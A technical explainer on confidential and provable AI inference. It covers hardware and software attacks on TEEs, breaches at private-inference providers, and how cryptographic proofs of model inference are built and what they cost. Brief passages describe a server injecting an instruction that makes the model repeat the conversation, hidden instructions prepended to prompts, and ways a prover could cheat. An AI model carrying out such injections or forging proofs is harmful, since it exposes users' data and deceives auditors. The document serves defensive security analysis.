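Chip makers' guarantees do cover attacks by whoever controls the server's software, but some of these attacks also succeed. *Mior* (2026) defeats AMD's SEV-SNP without physical access to the hardware. A malicious host misdirects the processor's internal traffic at startup, so critical memory protections never take effect. The host can then read and modify a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover fragments of a protected machine's data from an AMD processor's cache. In one respect, software attacks are worse for users than interposer attacks, because guarding the building does not prevent them.

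But vendors accept responsibility for such flaws and can often fix them. AMD listed the SKYFALL flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. On 11 November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in that month's advisories from Intel and AMD, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

Because attestation evidence reflects the firmware version, a client can refuse machines that lack the latest fix. This works only if the client applies a strict policy, and clients remain exposed between the discovery of a flaw and the arrival of the patch. Chip makers can also revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, so that its signatures no longer pass verification, but they have to know which chip it was. KU Leuven warns that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace,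 so a thief who uses a stolen key sparingly might go unnoticed for a long time.

### A flaw in the attested software

In November 2026 an intruder broke into NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference run in TEEs, without attacking a chip. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the breach to a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models on the company's servers. The vulnerability let the intruder execute code on one inference server. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as that server processed them, including those from customers who had chosen confidential mode.

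From there the intruder reached other systems. NEAR AI confirmed that the intruder stole account details for about 100 users and accessed the chat history, settings and logs of 18 software agents that ran outside the TEE. Two customers' access keys had appeared in logs. The company found no sign that anyone had read stored chats or uploaded files. It fixed SGLang on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and notified the users whose data it knew had been accessed.

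*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two more mistakes by NEAR AI that contributed to the failure. SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights can run incoming data as code, so it should require a password. NEAR AI's public configuration files show that the company never set one. A second bug, in a proxy NEAR AI had written, let outside requests reach the administrative functions. NEAR AI's report mentions neither the missing password nor the proxy. SC Media's *Significant security flaws flagged in LangSmith, SGLang* had already reported other SGLang flaws that allowed attackers to run code remotely.

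A genuine attestation would have looked the same during the break-in as at any other time, because the server had loaded the approved program with the approved configuration, and the vulnerability was part of both. NEAR AI concedes that confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host, but not someone who exploits a bug in the protected software. With the same access, the intruder could in principle also have changed the model's answers or weights unnoticed.

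### Gaps in deployment

Phala also serves models only from TEEs. It was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed in November 2026 after test prompts had leaked. Miller writes that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The way in was a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE, according to Phala's incident report, which Miller cites. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the leak. Before the removal, OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic. It sent none after 11 November.

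An open-source developer, Steve Phillips, had already warned that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in development mode. A public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, re-checks the attestations of several providers every day. On 5 May 2026 it recorded that every model under Phala's name on the RedPill service was starting from a developer version of the operating system, with a login for the operator. Someone with that login has full control of the virtual machine and could read prompts or replace the model. It is unclear whether the server breached in November had the same setting.

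The login was part of the measured software, so anyone who looked up what the hash in Phala's attestations stood for could find it. A client that accepted only the production version would have refused to connect. Most clients evidently did not check, or did not know what to check for. The registry also found that Phala's verification tool read the signed statements from Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services without verifying the signatures.

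Venice, a reseller of private inference, had a weakness in how the parts of its system were connected. Its encrypted chat passes through Venice's servers on the way to a TEE at NEAR AI or Phala. The user's software sends a public key, which the program inside the TEE uses to encrypt the answer. Miller says this key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, in a header that Venice's server rewrites each time, as Venice's documentation confirms. An insider, or someone who broke into that server, could substitute their own key and read the answer. KTibow, the researcher who reported the problem in November 2026, says the server could also insert an instruction telling the model to repeat everything said so far, which would expose the rest of the conversation.

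KTibow found a vulnerability, not evidence that anyone had exploited it. Even during an attack, the TEE would have behaved correctly, encrypting the answer for whichever key it received. Moving the key inside the encrypted request would prevent an attacker from substituting another key, but no improvement to the chip would.

### Do these cases discredit the approach?

Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, yet one of the three providers removed was apparently TEE-based. One case in three is very little evidence that TEE-based providers are worse. The comparison is also uneven, because staff with server access at an ordinary provider can read prompts or change models at any time, and no attestation would reveal it.

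Defenders of TEEs can fairly say that the chip did its job at NEAR AI and would have done so at Phala if the company had used it properly. The technology is therefore not worthless, but that is less comforting to a customer, who buys a whole service and loses the same data whichever part fails. A strict client could have protected its user at Phala by checking the available evidence of the developer version, but strictness would not have helped at NEAR AI, where an attacker could have entered through the approved program.

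The bus attacks are different again, because they make the attestation itself false. So far they are researchers' demonstrations, while the break-ins at NEAR AI and Phala happened to paying customers. For a server in a reputable data centre, a bug or a careless setting therefore looks like the more pressing risk, and an attestation still rules out a good deal, including a model swap by a provider who only rents the machine. For hardware in the hands of an anonymous owner, the criticism seems to me-

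### Audits, bounties and public logs

Publishing the attested code helps only if competent people read it, and few have been paid to do so. Miller knows of one professional audit, which zkSecurity carried out in 2025. It covered dstack, the open-source toolkit underlying NEAR AI's and Phala's services and therefore Venice's encrypted chat. Miller knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a standing reward for reporting flaws) covering this software.

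Volunteers do most of the other reviewing, and their record is mixed. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July 2026. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September they noted that only NEAR AI's proxy shielded those functions from outside requests. But they missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy, and the intruder needed both. Four volunteer reviews of Venice's scheme since March, one of them Miller's own, had also missed the exposed key.

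Public records made these reviews possible. NEAR AI publishes its configurations and logs changes to the approved software on a blockchain, so outsiders can establish what ran on a given day. This is how Miller could trace the missing password later. Clients can also use these records to refuse any version that nobody has reviewed. In May 2026, one client compared the attested model with the requested one and found that NEAR AI's service had answered a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 with a Qwen model. The registry does not include a reason for the swap.

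The registry also grades providers, and it draws on audits that Miller publishes, so the registry and Miller are not independent sources. In May it gave Phala the lowest grade because of the operator's login. Six months before the break-in, it gave NEAR AI the next grade up, on condition that the user had a strict client. The grade reflected whether an operator could change the software without being detected, but the intruder did not need to change it.

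## How a proof of inference is built and checked

Unlike an attestation, a cryptographic proof of inference does not require trust in the chip, its maker or everyone who can open the machine, because the checker only has to run a calculation on a file.

The provider commits to the weights once, when it releases the model. For each request, it runs the model in whole numbers and records every intermediate value. Cryptographers call this record the witness. The provider then writes each step as an equation and proves that the recorded values satisfy all the equations. Checking the equations one by one would take longer than rerunning the model, so proof systems use random tests that each cover an enormous number of equations.

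### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to test a matrix product without recomputing it. Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but suppose the provider returns [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The checker picks a random vector r, say (2, 3). Multiplying B by r gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by that result gives (104, 236). The provider's product times r should give the same vector but gives (104, 239), so the product is wrong. The second entries differ by 3, which is the second entry of r, so the check would miss this error only if r's second entry were zero.

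Proof systems do these calculations in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime called the modulus. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p, so modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9. If the checker draws r at random from the whole field, the second entry of r is zero with probability 1/p. Freivalds' original guarantee was much weaker, because a wrong product could pass with probability up to one half (*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, 2017).

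For two n × n matrices, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes n³. At n = 5,120, a typical width for a large model, the usual way takes about 1,700 times as many multiplications as the check. *Slalom* (2018) applied the check to neural networks by having a TEE hand multiplications to an untrusted processor and check the results. Because the weights don't change between requests, the TEE could do part of each check in advance.

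The checker needs the matrices, which is a drawback for a provider with a secret model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment to the weights does not let an auditor multiply them by a random vector. *Maverick* (2026), a paper unrelated to Meta's model, explains that the check also saves no computation when a matrix multiplies a single vector. This happens when a model generates one token for one user.

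Proof systems can avoid the second problem by waiting until the reply is complete. The provider then runs the model once more over the prompt and reply together, processing all tokens in parallel, and proves that each token of the reply was the right one for its position. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the finished sequence in this way instead of proving the generation loop. The first problem needs a different test.

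### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck lets a checker test the total of a very long sum while doing hardly any of the addition. For example, suppose g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1, and the provider claims that the values of g add up to 11 over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1. The claim is correct, since g(0,0) = 1, g(1,0) = 3, g(0,1) = 1 and g(1,1) = 6.

The provider sums g over y only, leaving the first variable as X, and sends the checker the resulting line, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 7X + 2. The checker confirms that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to the claimed total of 11. It then picks a random challenge, say 5, and computes 7 × 5 + 2 = 37. The provider now has to prove that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 37, which is a claim about two values instead of four.

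Next the provider sends g(5,Y) = 11 + 15Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26, which add to 37 as they should. The checker picks a second challenge, say 3, and computes 11 + 15 × 3 = 56. Finally it evaluates g itself at (5,3), gets 10 + 45 + 1 = 56, and accepts.

If the provider instead claims a total of 12, the correct line no longer matches that total, so the provider has to send a false one. Each false message then requires another.

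| Step | True total, 11 | False total, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 7X + 2 | 8X + 2 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Value at challenge 5 | 37 | 42 |
| Second message | 11 + 15Y | 11 + 20Y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 11 + 26 = 37 | 11 + 31 = 42 |
| Value at challenge 3 | 56 | 71 |
| The checker's own g(5,3) | 56, so it accepts | 56, so it rejects |

The cheating provider escapes detection only if a false line meets the true one at the challenge, and two different lines meet at most once. Here 8X + 2 and 7X + 2 meet at X = 0. If the checker had drawn 0, both lines would have given 2, and the provider could have answered honestly from then on. The chance of this is at most 1/p in each round, or 2/p over both rounds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the general bound. For a polynomial with n variables and degree at most d in each, a false total passes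 with probability at most nd divided by the size of the field.

A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so a billion terms need only 30. But the checker still needs the value of g at one random point, and in a language model g depends on billions of weights and intermediate values.

### From one sum to a whole model

Any list of numbers can define a polynomial like g. The polynomial g is the multilinear extension of the list 1, 3, 1, 6, which means it has those values at the four 0/1 inputs and has degree one in each variable. Its value at any other point is a weighted sum of the whole list. At (5,3) the weights are 8, −10, −12 and 15, and 8 × 1 − 10 × 3 − 12 × 1 + 15 × 6 = 56. Changing any entry of the list changes the value at almost every point, so a single value at a random point can stand for the entire list.

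To check a product C = AB, the checker picks a random point and asks for the value of C's extension there. This value is a sum of products, each of a value from A and one from B. Sumcheck reduces it to one claim about A and one about B. In a model, B contains a layer's weights, and the provider proves the claim about B by opening its commitment to them. A contains the intermediate values that entered the layer, so the claim about A becomes a claim about the output of the previous step. The proof works backwards from the reply until it reaches the prompt, which the checker already knows.

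Proving a matrix multiplication takes little computation compared with the multiplication itself. Passing 2,048 tokens through a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix takes about 54 billion multiplications. By Solberg's formula, the sumcheck adds about 37 million field operations, although these are slower than the operations a GPU does for inference. Other parts of the proof are harder and take most of the computation.

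In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider instead makes a separate proof for each layer. A chain of hashes links the proofs, so that each layer's input must match the previous layer's output. Different machines can then prove different layers at the same time. The chances of error add up, but if each one is 2⁻¹²⁸, the total for a 32-layer model is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

### Whole numbers and the modulus

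A proof system that runs a model in whole numbers needs an exact definition of every step. Sable stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, scales each column by a power of two, and gives an exact rule for every rounding.

The provider must serve this integer model, as Solberg requires. If it serves the floating-point original instead, an honest provider may be unable to prove its own reply when two tokens are nearly tied. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to keep the original model by proving, for a random sample of steps, that the recorded results are within a permitted rounding error. This guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computing work and still pass.

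Rounding is awkward to express in a finite field, where numbers have no natural order. To prove that 43 divided by 8, rounded down, is 5, the provider records the quotient and the remainder, then proves that 43 = 8 × 5 + 3 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 7. If the arithmetic is done modulo 101, a false quotient of 18 with a remainder of 0 also passes both checks, because 8 × 18 = 144, which leaves 43 after division by 101. Requiring the quotient to lie between 0 and 11 rules this out, since the largest possible result is then 8 × 11 + 7 = 95, which is too small to wrap around the modulus.

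Values in real models come close to the limit. Sable's modulus is 2,130,706,433, slightly less than 2³¹, and adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already give about 2²⁹. Solberg describes how wrapping could defeat the check on the step that rescales a layer's values. If a sum of squares is 130,050 and the provider multiplies it by 2¹⁴, the result exceeds the modulus by 32,767. That remainder is in the valid range for the next step, so a false scale would have passed. Sable therefore limits the sum before the multiplication and adds bounds to every other equation to prevent wrapping. Fields with numbers of about 256 bits have ample room for any intermediate value, but their arithmetic is slower.

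Rounding can also undermine a proof whose arithmetic is correct. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) examines systems that prove properties of a network, such as fairness or resistance to small changes in the input. Earlier protocols treated the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, so rounding errors could lead them to certify a property the network did not have.

### Lookup tables for softmax and other steps

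Field equations can express addition and multiplication directly, but some steps of a model need other operations. Softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one, needs an exponential. Other steps need square roots or functions such as GELU, which the model applies to intermediate values between matrix products. For these operations, the system fixes a table of all permitted input–output pairs in advance, and the provider proves that every pair in its record appears in the table.

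A table of squares shows how this works. It contains the pairs (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9). The checker picks a random multiplier, say 10, and combines each pair (x, y) into the single number x + 10y, which gives 11, 42 and 93. If the provider used the square of 2 twice and the square of 3 once, its record contains 42, 42 and 93. A common method called LogUp then compares two sums at a random number Z:

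1/(Z − 42) + 1/(Z − 42) + 1/(Z − 93) = 0/(Z − 11) + 2/(Z − 42) + 1/(Z − 93)

The left side is computed from the record, and the numerators on the right count how often the provider used each row of the table. If the provider had claimed that the square of 2 is 5, the record would contain 52, and the left side would have a term 1/(Z − 52) that nothing on the right can match. The sums would then differ at almost every Z.

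LogUp also has a wrapping problem. If a provider uses the same false pair exactly p times, where p is the field's modulus, its terms add up to p/(Z − 52), which is zero in the field, so the false pair has no effect on the sum. Proving 16,384 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than Sable's modulus, so Sable splits them into batches of at most about a billion.

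For softmax, a Sable provider first states the highest score in each row and subtracts every score from it. It looks up each difference in a table of exponentials, whose outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 1,024. Then it adds up the outputs and uses a table of reciprocals to divide by the total. If the provider states too low a maximum, the differences for the scores above it are negative, and the table of exponentials has no entries for negative inputs. Another check confirms that the stated maximum is one of the scores.

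Tables introduce some rounding error, which can be very small. Wang uses tables with 65,536 entries and measured an average error of 0.026% for GELU and 0.003% for the reciprocal square root in normalization. The tested models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text, changed by less than one part in 10,000, too little for the experiment to measure. Tables also handle simple range checks, such as showing that a remainder lies between 0 and 7. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) handles matrix multiplication and the rounding after it together, and reduces the multiplication to a sumcheck at a random point.

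### Commitments that open at any point

At the end of a sumcheck, the checker still has to verify a claim such as "the extension of the weights has the value 56 at this point". A polynomial commitment fixes the weights and later lets the provider prove the extension's value at any point the checker chooses. An ordinary hash of the weights does not help, because the checker would need all the weights to use it.

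Hash-based schemes first spread the data out with an error-correcting code. For example, the data (3, 1) can be represented by the line 3 + X, whose values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Changing the data to (3, 2) changes the values to 3, 5, 7 and 9, and only the first stays the same. With a code that doubles the length of the data, changing even one weight among millions alters more than half of the encoded list, so a modest number of random samples can expose the change.

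The provider then hashes the entries of the encoded list, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. The provider can reveal any entry together with the few hashes that connect it to the commitment.

To prove a value at a chosen point, the provider folds the list repeatedly, each time using a challenge to combine pairs of entries into a list half as long, until only the value remains. The checker samples entries to confirm that each list follows from the previous one. A Sable proof opens each column of weights in 153 random places. If a quarter of the entries were wrong, the probability that all 153 samples would miss them is below 10⁻¹⁹.

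Elliptic-curve schemes use a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible for today's computers. The provider commits to a list of values by multiplying a different public point by each value and adding the results into a single point. Proofs can be very short. In NanoZK, the proof for each half of a layer is under 4 kilobytes, however wide the model is.

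Xia and colleagues compared elliptic-curve and hash-based proofs of the same transformer block, which is one layer of a language model. The elliptic-curve proofs were under 1 megabyte, and the hash-based proof was 6.6 megabytes. But the hash-based proof took 9.3 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check, compared with about 14 and 6 seconds for the elliptic-curve proofs. The schemes also used different finite fields, so the commitments alone may not explain these differences. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve schemes but probably not the hash-based ones.

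### Replacing the checker's challenges with hashes

So far the checker has had to answer every message with a fresh random number. This is impractical for a provider with millions of users, and it leaves nothing for a later auditor to verify. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the checker's random numbers with hashes. After each message, the provider hashes everything it has sent so far, including the commitments, the prompt and the reply, and uses the hash as the next challenge. The proof is then a file, and anyone checking it can recompute the hashes.

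The provider must fix each message before it learns the challenge that follows. If the provider in the example above knew beforehand that the first challenge would be 5, it could falsely claim a total of 20 and send the line 6X + 7. This line's values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 13, which add up to 20. Its value at 5 is 37, the same as the true line's, so every later check would pass. Hashing prevents this because the challenge is computed from the message, so any change to the message produces a new challenge.

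A provider can still try many messages in private and publish only one that works. In the two-round example with a modulus of 101, a false claim passes with probability up to 2/101 (the soundness error), so a cheat might succeed after about 50 attempts. Even a one-in-a-billion chance is too high, because a GPU can compute billions of hashes a second. Sable therefore draws its sumcheck challenges from a much larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, each made of four ordinary field numbers, while the model's own values remain small.

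Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. This figure includes a proof of work, a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes to solve for each new attempt. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have at most about a one in 550 billion chance of succeeding. Song sets a similar target of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ after the same number of attempts.

To verify the finished file, the checker recomputes the challenges, adds up the two values in each sumcheck round, and tests the openings of the commitments. Solberg insists that the weight commitment and the hash that fixes the lookup tables must never come from the provider, since a provider that chose its own table of exponentials could change the model without changing the weights. For an open model, anyone can recompute both from the published files. The checker also has to turn the text into tokens itself and see the whole input, because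 otherwise the proof could cover a prompt with hidden instructions in front of it. A random number from the client determines the sampling seed, so the provider cannot simply pick a convenient one.

Software can fail to make one of these connections. Xia and colleagues tested a revised public version of the prover zkLLM and found that it did not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proved. When they altered only the weights, the proof still passed. The flaw was in the code rather than the mathematics of the protocol, but a user of that code would have had no assurance about which model had run.

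### What zero-knowledge adds

A short, convincing proof can still reveal secrets. Allen and colleagues note that people in the blockchain industry often call a proof "ZK" (zero-knowledge) when it is only succinct, meaning compact. The first message in the sumcheck example, 7X + 2, leaks information because the checker can evaluate it at 0 and 1 to learn that the two values with x = 0 add up to 2 and the two with x = 1 add up to 9.

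The openings in each Sable proof reveal entries of the encoded weights at 153 random places per column, and half of a column's entries are enough to reconstruct the whole column. Solberg calculates that a client could recover every weight after about 19,000 proofs. Sable has no zero-knowledge protection, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who does not know the secrets could have produced messages that look the same. Providers usually achieve this by adding random values. For sumcheck, the provider can commit to a random polynomial and add it to g. The messages then look random, but the checker can still account for the addition at the end. For a hash-based commitment, the provider can mix random numbers into the data before encoding it. Each opening uses up some of this randomness, so a commitment in FlashProve, the system Anthropic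 announced in November 2026, can serve only a limited number of proofs. Anthropic classes FlashProve as a zkSNARK, the common name for a proof that is zero-knowledge, succinct and non-interactive.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide a user's prompt from an outside auditor. In NanoZK, the auditor may receive only a commitment to the prompt, so a patient could show that a particular medical model gave a certain answer without disclosing the question.

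Missing proofs can also leak information. A Sable provider must abort if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, and whether that happens depends on the weights. Song argues that if a system sometimes cannot produce a proof for such numerical reasons, an attacker can send many prompts and learn about the hidden values from the pattern of refusals. Masking the proofs does not prevent this.

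### Why proving costs far more than computing

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues published measurements of six provers, the programs that generate proofs. The slowdown is how much longer proving takes than running the same computation in unmodified PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on the same machine. A dash means they had no compatible baseline.

| Prover | Workload | Proving time | Slowdown | Where the time went |
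|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of Llama 2 7B, 1,024 tokens | 33.6 s | 341× | Opening commitments, 36% |
| zkLLM | The same, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 s | 249× | Computing the witness, 44% |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M, 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | – | Mostly rounding and activation lookups, with their sumchecks |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a 7B model, 64 tokens | 38 s | 5,000× | Opening commitments, 47% |
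| VeriLoRA | The same, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 11,100× | Lookups, 27–39%; openings, 26% |
| Expander | One transformer block | 9.3–14.2 s | – | Sumchecks, 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | Part of one layer, without attention | 400 s | – | Making commitments, 56% |
| VeriDP | One private training step, very small networks | 0.11–0.16 s | 92–143× | Almost nothing on commitments |

The times show that no single operation makes proving slow. They can't be used to rank the provers, which ran different tasks with different fields and security levels.

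Part of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk, whereas field elements have between 31 and about 256 bits. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes many smaller multiplications, followed by a reduction modulo p. Until very recently, provers did not use the GPU's fastest matrix units.

The witness is another burden because a proof has to account for every intermediate value, while a GPU running normal inference discards most of them right after use. For 16,384 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model, Sable's witness contains about 600 billion field elements. At four bytes each, they would take up 2.4 terabytes, about 75 times the size of the model's 8-bit weights. When the input doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the share of time zkLLM spent computing the witness rose by 12 percentage points, partly because attention compares every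 token with the earlier ones.

The provider must then commit to this data by encoding and hashing it or multiplying curve points by it. In one test that Xia and colleagues cite, a powerful server processor took 463 seconds to produce a hash-based commitment to 268 million values, with its proof. Weights are easier to handle than intermediate values because they don't change, so the provider can commit to them once. VeriLoRA took about 11.5 seconds to open the weights at every input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Longer inputs spread the fixed time for the weights over more tokens, which helps explain why zkLLM's slowdown fell from 341 to 249.

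Moving data between memory and processor took at most 8% of the time wherever the team could measure it. Running out of memory was a more serious problem. A fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. For a model with only 270 million parameters, DeepProve's use of the server's main memory rose from 60 to 260 gigabytes as the input grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens.

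Better engineering can reduce these costs, but speeding up individual steps doesn't always make the whole proof much faster. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, including a generally faster method of adding curve points and keeping data on the GPU instead of writing it to disk. Some steps became faster and others slower, so the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Speeding up one operation also tends to make another the bottleneck. Chimera, another system they reviewed, made sumcheck almost eight times faster, but the whole proof became at most 1.64 times faster because the commitments then took up most of the time.

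## What proofs of large models cost and cover in 2026

In 2024, proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took almost 15 minutes. By November 2026, a single GPU could prove inference on models with 32 billion and 400 billion parameters at dozens of tokens a second. Proving still takes many times as much computation as the inference itself. A valid proof covers a whole reply in one system but, by default, only a single token in another.

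### From zkLLM to Attestable

The 2024 figure comes from zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens with Llama 2 13B on an A100, a GPU from the NVIDIA generation before Hopper. Before that, a one-time commitment to the weights took 986 seconds. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. But Solberg points out that zkLLM approximates steps such as softmax without defining exactly which integer model the provider has to serve.

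Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested *zkGPT* on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. Their prover took 21.8 seconds on a server CPU, without a GPU. They do not state the number of tokens, but Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that it was 32, which gives 0.68 seconds per token. DeepProve, also running on CPUs, proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

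In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and reported proving Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second on one H100. Its proofs were 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labelled these as alpha results, limited to about 16,000 tokens and integer matrix multiplications. Attestable had not published its proof system or a soundness analysis, so outsiders could not judge how hard its proofs would be to forge. FlashProve and Sable, which both appeared in November 2026, are open source.

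### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, starting from a third party's 4-bit version of the weights. The commitment covers all 400 billion weights, but the prover's work grows only with the roughly 17 billion each token uses. The prover keeps the weights in the server's main memory and sends them to the GPU one layer at a time. It can therefore run on one 80-gigabyte H100 if the server has about 290 gigabytes of main memory (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

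The prover handles many more tokens per second when it batches requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17.41 tokens a second for a single request, or just under a minute for 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 such requests runs at 111.23 tokens a second and uses some nine seconds of GPU time per request. The whole batch takes about 221 seconds, so users wait almost four minutes for a proof, although they can read the reply in the meantime. A batch of 64 reaches 123.31 tokens a second, but according to the project's documentation, that size is unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card.

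Each 1,024-token request has a proof of 18.78 megabytes, several thousand times the size of the text. The client also downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, and the client doesn't need a GPU.

The baseline for the overhead is vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, running Maverick at 8-bit precision on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving across the test runs. At the heaviest load tested, the ratio was 94, because a busy server spends less GPU time on each token. At a ratio of 72, a provider that uses ten GPUs for serving would need about 720 more to prove every request.

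A request can't exceed 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a short question and answer but not for a long document or a coding session.

### A commitment with a limited number of uses

FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to Maverick's weights, and the provider can then use that commitment to prove at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests. A provider that proved requests one at a time could prove only 688,127 requests with the same commitment.

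Each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Suppose the provider hides a secret, 3, in the line 3 + 4X, where the 4 is random. The line's value at X = 2, which is 11, reveals nothing about the secret, because the lines 5 + 3X and 1 + 5X pass through the same point. A second value would determine the line and therefore reveal the secret.

A single H100 would need almost five years to use up a commitment, while 1,000 of them sharing one would need less than two days. Even then, the 39 minutes needed to make a new commitment is comparatively little. Assuring clients that the model is the same is harder, because the new commitment contains fresh random numbers and looks unrelated to the old one even if the weights haven't changed. If the model is secret, clients would need a separate proof that the weights are the same, or they would have to take the provider's word for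 it.

Sable's commitment contains no random numbers and serves any number of proofs, at the price of the gradual leak of weights described earlier.

### Sable

Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, measured Sable mainly on Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token. On one RTX PRO 6000, a 96-gigabyte Blackwell GPU, a proof for a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds. One proof covering four such sequences took 253 seconds, less than three times as long, because the sequences share the work on the weights. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total length, took 398 seconds. Its attention step makes about four times as many comparisons as those of the four shorter sequences combined.

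At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents per sequence in the batch of four. The 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents. Solberg's serving engine runs the same integer model on the 4,096-token job in 1.86 seconds, which costs about 0.13 cents. Proving takes 50 times as long as serving for that job and 41 times as long for the longest sequence. These timings exclude the one-time weight commitment and about 24 minutes of compilation when a machine first runs the prover.

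The 4,096-token proof is 135 megabytes and takes one processor core 19 seconds to check. The 16,384-token proof is 346 megabytes and takes 40 seconds. Solberg describes Sable as a tool for auditors of open models, since no service could attach a file this large to every reply.

The planned remedy is recursion, in which the provider runs the checker and proves that it accepted the original proof. The user would then receive only the second, much smaller proof. Most of the checker's work is hashing, and Solberg has built the part that proves the hashes, but not the rest of the recursive layer. He estimates that this part would add about 5.5 seconds for a 4,096-token proof.

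The lack of zero-knowledge also limits batching. A checker needs every prompt and reply in a batch to verify the proof, so customers whose requests shared a proof would have to see each other's texts to check it. Each batch must therefore contain only one customer's requests or be checked by an auditor entitled to see them all.

### One token or the whole reply

Suppose a user sends a 300-token question and receives a 200-token answer sampled at a temperature of 0.7. By default, a FlashProve proof takes text as input and shows which next token the integer model ranks highest, the one greedy decoding would choose. The proof does not show where the input came from, so if a cheaper model wrote the first 199 tokens of the answer, a proof about the 200th could still pass. Covering the whole answer this way would take 200 proofs totaling nearly 3.8 gigabytes. Even an honest answer might fail, because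 at a temperature of 0.7 the software sometimes draws a token that is not ranked highest.

FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice. This should expose a substitute that often picks words to which the real model assigns low probability, but it could miss one whose choices would also be acceptable under the real model. Neither mode checks the random draw. If the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply also passes. Solberg, who has a competing system, describes these limits, but he also lists where FlashProve is ahead, including zero-knowledge, smaller proofs and a machine-checked protocol.

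A Sable proof covers the whole answer. Its statement contains the prompt, the reply, the weight commitment, the temperature, the maximum length, the list of tokens that end a reply, and a random number from the client. The proof passes only if the integer model, sampling with the seed derived from these values, produces the same sequence of tokens. An end token may appear only in the last position, and must appear there unless the reply has reached its maximum length. In a test at temperature 1.0, checking the sampling added no measurable time.

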